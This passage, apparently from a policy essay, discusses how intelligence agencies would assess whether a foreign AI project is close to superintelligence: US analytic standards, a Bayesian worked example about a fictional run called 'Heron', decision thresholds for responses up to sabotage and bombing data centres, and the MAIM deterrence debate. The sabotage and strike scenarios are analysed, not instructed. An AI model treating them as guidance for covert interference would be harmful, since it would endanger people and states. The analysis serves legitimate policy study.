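Frequent model releases also let analysts learn from their mistakes. The CIA could not check its forecasts of Soviet progress against a series of smaller bombs. An agency following Chinese AI could write down the probability that the next DeepSeek or Moonshot model will reach a given score on a fixed set of tests, then check the result within months. After twenty or thirty releases, it would have some idea of how well calibrated its forecasts were and whether it consistently underestimated Chinese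 developers. It could also ask analysts to name in advance the result that would change their minds, which might have helped analysts assess the Bitterfeld calcium.

Even if intelligence agencies judged released models accurately, that would be limited evidence that they could judge a hidden one, especially if its owners kept releasing ordinary models as cover.

Industry specialists could help analysts recognise a technical shortcut. In 1949 the Air Force sent its samples to a private company, Tracerlab, and to the government laboratory at Los Alamos. The Cipher Brief complains that today's intelligence analysts must get through onerous procedures before they can contact American technology companies. The CIA unit that was reported in December suggests that contact is increasing. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI as the companies receiving its intelligence,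 according to Stan. Their engineers could probably tell the CIA whether a rumoured Chinese method was plausible. But the same companies might gain contracts or lighter regulation if the government believed China was catching up, so the CIA would also need advice from specialists with nothing to gain from the answer.

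## How would analysts reach a verdict, and what would errors cost?

Once an intelligence agency has counted a foreign developer's chips, recruited a source and tested the developer's public models, analysts have to turn this evidence into a judgement that a president can use. American intelligence agencies have common rules for doing so, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). These rules cover only intelligence agencies, so a regulator building a case against an American company would follow administrative and criminal law instead.

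### The American standards

In the 1970s, Samuel Wilson, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did, according to Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can*. Today's analysts must express probabilities in words from a fixed scale, with each word standing for a range of percentages.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
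|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should also state their confidence, which depends on the quality of their evidence and reasoning. An analyst with a century of river records might consider a flood next year very unlikely, with high confidence. An analyst with only a rumour to go on might give the same probability with low confidence. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two.

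The Iraq failure helped produce these rules. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was one of several that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

Under other rules, analysts should separate what they know from what they assume, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. They should consider other explanations, particularly when an improbable event would have large consequences. They should also name the indicators that would change their minds, explain any change from earlier judgements, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. ODNI adds that analysts shouldn't avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.

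Section 603 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would write most of this into law, repeating much of the directive almost word for word. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May, and it is now before the Senate. Agency heads could add to the standards but not contradict them. However, the bill relies on the directive for the probability terms, so a future director could apparently still change those.

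Most reports would also need a section explaining their sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives, but the bill exempts those under 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief, the daily intelligence summary. An urgent warning about a foreign training run would probably be exempt, so the president might see the conclusion without the explanation. Agencies would have to measure how well they follow the standards, but the bill doesn't explicitly require them to check how often their forecasts come true, which Mandel and Barnes did for Canadian analysts.

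### A sample judgement

Suppose a foreign developer is partway through a large post-training run called Heron. Under these standards, the key judgement might read:

> The Heron run is likely to produce, by 30 June 2027, a model that outperforms leading specialists at nearly all cognitive work that people do on computers. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends mainly on one source in the project, who has seen some test results but not the tests. Since October the project has also stopped publishing research and withdrawn its staff from foreign conferences. We assume that the project's managers have not misled the source. If they have, Heron is very unlikely to produce such a model. Heron may instead be an ordinary frontier model, and a new secrecy rule may explain the project's silence. We would favour that explanation if the project began selling the model abroad. We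 would doubt it if a second source reported that AI research had continued for weeks without the project's staff. In September we saw almost no chance that Heron would produce a model this capable. One agency dissents and considers it unlikely, because it believes the secrecy rule fully explains the silence.

The judgement describes an ability and a date without using the word "superintelligence", so people who define that word differently can agree on what the judgement means, and analysts can check it later if they get access to the model. Lawyers and policymakers can decide separately whether such a model would meet the definition in a particular law or treaty.

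Analysts can judge a conclusion "likely" and still have "low confidence" in that judgment. This means their best estimate of its probability is between 55% and 80%, but one good new report could change that estimate a great deal.

### Where the probability comes from

Analysts can combine evidence with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

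The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

In September the agency puts the probability that Heron will reach that level at 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Then the source reports. If such a report is 20 times as probable when Heron is going to reach that level as when it isn't, the odds rise to 0.408, a probability of 29%.

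The end of publishing and the withdrawal from conferences are weaker signals, with a ratio of 3 each. If they are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 3 twice, which gives odds of 3.67, or 79%. But a single secrecy order might have caused both. In that case, the second signal adds no information once the analyst knows the first, so the analyst should multiply by 3 only once, which gives odds of 1.22, or 55%.

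| Evidence | Odds | Probability | Official term |
|---|---|---|---|
| September estimate | 0.02 | 2% | Almost no chance |
| Adding the source's report | 0.41 | 29% | Unlikely |
| Adding both secrecy signals, if they repeat one another | 1.22 | 55% | Likely |
| Adding both secrecy signals, if they are independent | 3.67 | 79% | Likely |

The dissenting agency in the sample judgement gives the secrecy signals no weight, so its estimate stays at 29%. Analysts could investigate that disagreement by checking whether other developers in the same country went silent in the same week.

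The likelihood ratios are much harder to check. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so no agency has records of what a project looks like shortly before it produces one. Analysts can count how often ordinary frontier developers stop publishing, but they have to guess how often a developer close to building superintelligence would do so.

Analysts can count how often ordinary projects produce a given piece of evidence, and this limits the ratio because no probability can exceed 100%. If one in ten ordinary developers goes silent, the ratio for silence can't exceed 10. The ratio for the source's report can be 20 only if no more than 5% of ordinary projects would produce a similar report. The true share may be higher, since many researchers exaggerate their results. If the ratio were 5, the final probabilities would be 48% and 23% instead of 79% and 55%. Starting from 0.5% instead of 2%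 would have almost exactly the same effect.

Deception can reverse the meaning of a signal. If a project close to success kept publishing to hide its progress, while ordinary developers often stopped publishing for commercial reasons, silence would have a likelihood ratio below 1. It should then make analysts less worried.

A calculation like this is therefore only as reliable as the guesses behind it. It still helps find exactly where two analysts disagree, which is difficult if each says only "likely" or "unlikely".

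### When is the probability high enough to act?

Officials also have to compare the costs of the two possible errors. Call the probability that the project will produce superintelligence *p*. If the government acts against a harmless project, FP is the extra loss compared with leaving it alone. If the government does nothing about a real one, FN is the extra loss compared with acting. Then:

expected extra loss from acting = (1 − p) × FP

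expected extra loss from waiting = p × FN

Acting is better when p × FN is greater than (1 − p) × FP. Adding p × FP to both sides gives p × (FP + FN) > FP, so the government should act when:

p > FP / (FP + FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. Suppose one official thinks sabotaging a harmless project in a nuclear-armed country would be three times as bad as failing to stop a real one. That official's threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A colleague who thinks failing to stop a real project would be four times as bad has a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If both agree that the evidence supports a 55% probability that a project is real, the first waits and the second acts.

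The colleague would have acted on the source's report alone, so the secrecy signals don't affect that decision. The official with the 75% threshold would act only if those signals are independent, which would make the probability 79% rather than 55%. The analysts would write "likely" in the key judgement in either case, so this official should ask them for a numerical probability.

Analysts should also leave these costs to the officials. If an analyst calls the outcome likely because missing it would be a disaster, the disaster is counted twice, since the official's threshold already allows for it.

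The threshold depends on the response too. Here is how one official might weigh four responses to Heron, again with invented numbers.

| Response | FP compared with FN | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Assign more satellites and spies | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Demand an explanation or an inspection | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Secretly disrupt the run | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Bomb the data centre | 9 to 1 | 90% |

After the source's report, at 29%, this official would demand an inspection but would not yet approve sabotage.

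A domestic regulator usually has less drastic options. It could pause a run for two weeks and test the latest checkpoint. If the regulator was wrong, the company would lose some time and money, so a low threshold would be reasonable. Convicting an executive requires a much higher one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

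The formula can mislead officials who forget that acting against a real project also has drawbacks. If a strike would lead to nuclear war even when the intelligence was right, holding back might be no worse than striking, and no probability would justify the attack. If sabotage would delay a project by only three months, holding back gives up at most three months of delay.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike. The gain from success has to be at least:

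V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I is 1 and D is 100, a country with an even chance of success would need a gain of 102 to justify a strike. With a 10% chance, it would need 910. The paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this restraint, because the winner would be so dominant that the loser couldn't retaliate. That might encourage a country to race. But a country that bombed a rival's data centre before anyone had won would still face the rival's existing nuclear weapons, so the nuclear formula seems a better guide to that decision.

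*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that governments would start such a war. Policymakers without concrete evidence may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

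A government can also influence its rival's threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States might prevent such a war by reassuring adversaries that it wouldn't dominate them. Reassurance reduces FN in the formula. If the official with the 20% threshold came to think that failing to stop a real project would be only twice as bad as attacking a harmless one, the threshold would rise to 33%, and the source's report would no longer be enough to justify an attack.

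### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for acting on such judgements is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that losing control of it would threaten everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding, starting with covert interference in training runs and escalating, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres. They expect this threat to deter countries from trying to build superintelligence alone.

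MAIM's name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, which deters by threatening retaliation after a nuclear attack that everyone can see. MAIM instead threatens sabotage before a rival finishes building superintelligence, so it works only if governments can detect the attempt in time.

Jason Ross Arnold's article in AI Frontiers raises four objections about detection:

- Governments would mostly watch chips, data centres and computing power, but new algorithms, new model designs or better ways of learning from data could matter just as much.
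- Progress could come in bursts, too quickly for spies to report it and governments to respond.
- Development may spread across many laboratories and sites, which would stretch any intelligence service.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis. It also gives a country the chance to steal the secrets it is supposed to be monitoring, so rivals will respond with secrecy and disinformation.

Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. In his view, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". RAND researchers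 also argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, since a country would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and mutual inspection would reduce the danger. A determined rival would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down. They consider sabotage feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and AI chip supply chains are fragile.

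The disagreement about feasibility is partly about what sabotage has to achieve. Corrupting one training run is far easier than destroying a country's whole AI industry, so Hendrycks and Khoja could be right about corrupting a run and Mazarr about destroying an industry. But a delay of a few months is worth less to the attacker than a permanent halt, so the attacker would need a higher probability to justify the risk.

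Their reply about visibility is less satisfying. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the original paper claimed both that countries will sabotage each other by default and that governments should try to make the arrangement more stable. If countries will do so whatever anyone recommends, Hendrycks and Khoja are right that bad intelligence isn't a special problem for MAIM. But if governments can choose whether to adopt MAIM, bad intelligence is a reason not to, because a standing threat of sabotage makes each false alarm more likely to cause a conflict.

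Hendrycks and Khoja say that a threshold doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts similarly apply words such as "reasonable" every day. Asked in a Lawfare interview whether superintelligence in a single field, such as hacking, would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks said it would depend.

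An ambiguous red line can make a rival more careful, but it is less helpful to the analysts and officials who must decide whether the rival has crossed it. Cyberattacks are also an imperfect comparison, because a successful training run isn't obvious to everyone the way a blackout is.

Mazarr questions whether there will be a clear threshold to cross. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to turn into military or economic advantage. He recommends that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while investing in intelligence gathering and making their societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by two other RAND researchers (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also recommends resilience. If these researchers are right about gradual progress,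 a false negative would do less harm, and governments should require much stronger evidence before they attack. If they are wrong, a government that followed their advice might realise too late that its rival had an unbeatable lead.

### Tripwires instead of a verdict

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a vague threshold such as "AGI" wouldn't deter anyone. Their proposed threshold is a specific activity, a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation of AI without human help. This is a tripwire, an observable event that triggers a response whether or not anyone has concluded that superintelligence is near. The compute limits in the draft treaty are also tripwires.

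*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains what makes a good threshold for stopping an AI project. Other countries must be able to detect that a project has reached the threshold and stop it there, and stopping it must prevent the development of more capable AI.

A tripwire that meets all of these conditions is hard to find. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work, and some worried that early ones would hold back useful development.

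| Trigger | Advantage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict that superintelligence is near | It addresses the danger directly | It may come too late, and rivals and allies can dispute it |
| An unauthorised run above a compute limit | Inspectors can measure it | It catches many harmless runs and misses efficient small ones |
| AI research that runs without human researchers | It is close to the feared process | Outsiders can barely see it, and it may leave little time to respond |
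| Refusal to admit inspectors | Everyone can see it | It reveals little about the AI, and countries refuse for many reasons |

Hendrycks and Khoja's tripwire is especially difficult for an intelligence service because a fleet of AI researchers could consist of copies of a finished model. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they thought this difficulty mattered less because existing models didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up research very much. That view is harder to defend now that agents do a large amount of research work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

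Governments could also ban particular kinds of AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, some of which aren't ready to use. They include whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. A domestic regulator could use all four. An intelligence service watching a foreign country can't get a search warrant there, and it can review the code only by stealing it or with the other government's agreement.

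Tripwires based on a model's abilities require testing the model, and they are often vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and similar documents are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A rule against models that could "greatly accelerate" AI research, for instance, would raise most of the same disputes as the word "superintelligence".

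A tripwire still requires judgement, because someone has to decide in advance how much risk justifies which response. But experts can debate that for months, and the other country can learn the rule before breaking it, whereas in a crisis there might not be time for either. The main disadvantage is that a rival who knows the rule can work right up to the limit or find a way around it.

Governments could reduce the harm from false positives by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. If a rival trained a model above an agreed limit, demanding an inspection would be proportionate even if most such models were harmless. Bombing a data centre on the same evidence would not be, because the harm from a false positive would be too great.

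### Political pressure

A president might want analysts to find a threat in order to justify sabotage, or to find none in order to protect a trade deal. Under the directive, analysts must not let a preference for a particular policy influence their judgements. An official called the analytic ombuds confidentially hears complaints about bias and politicisation. Analysts outside ODNI must normally complain within their own agencies first, unless they think doing so would expose them. A complaint could therefore easily last longer than the training run.

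The 2026 bill would legally require independence from politics, but its section on analytic standards doesn't mention the ombuds. Senator Ron Wyden, who voted against the bill, objected that it left out whistleblower protections included in earlier versions. His amendment on whistleblowers failed 9 to 8.

Rules for analysts also can't make leaders listen. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, Senator Michael Bennet writes that senior American officials apparently discounted their own agencies' assessments before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. He says those assessments differed from Israel's optimistic and mostly inaccurate forecasts of how the war would go. The assessments are classified, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warnings were.

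Politicians can also influence the answer by changing the definition of superintelligence, without altering the evidence. An official could push for a positive verdict on Heron by comparing it with typical professionals, or for a negative one by comparing it with tens of thousands of experts. This is another reason for a key judgement to describe specific abilities, and for governments to settle their definitions before they have a particular project in mind.

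### A short warning

The threshold formula applies when a government must choose now, but governments can often wait for more evidence. Suppose there is a 79% probability that the project is real, and the two errors are equally bad, at 100 units each. Acting immediately has an expected loss of 21 units, because there is a 21% chance that the project is harmless. Suppose also that a reliable source will settle the question in three weeks. Waiting then does harm only if the project is real and three weeks is too long to wait.

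If there is a 10% chance that the answer will come too late, waiting has an expected loss of 0.79 × 0.10 × 100, or about 8, which is much lower than the expected loss from acting now. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 40, and acting now is better. The two choices are equally good at about 27%. A government with little time may therefore have good reason to act on evidence that it would otherwise have checked first.

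Experts disagree about how much warning a government would have. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, has argued that AI systems improving themselves could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months to years. With a year's warning, an agency could recruit more sources, and the government could negotiate an inspection. With two weeks, the agency would have to rely on the sources it already had.

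This gets worse if each government thinks its rival will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, because each then has a reason to attack first, as Arnold points out. A government that expected an attack might also hide its project more thoroughly, which would leave the rival's analysts with even less evidence.

Preparation could save some time. In advance, analysts could draft judgements and officials could decide which responses they would consider at which probabilities. The 2026 bill would create a task force to coordinate warnings of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. None of the eleven sections in its AI title would create one for warnings of a foreign project close to superintelligence, although the bill's classified annex might.
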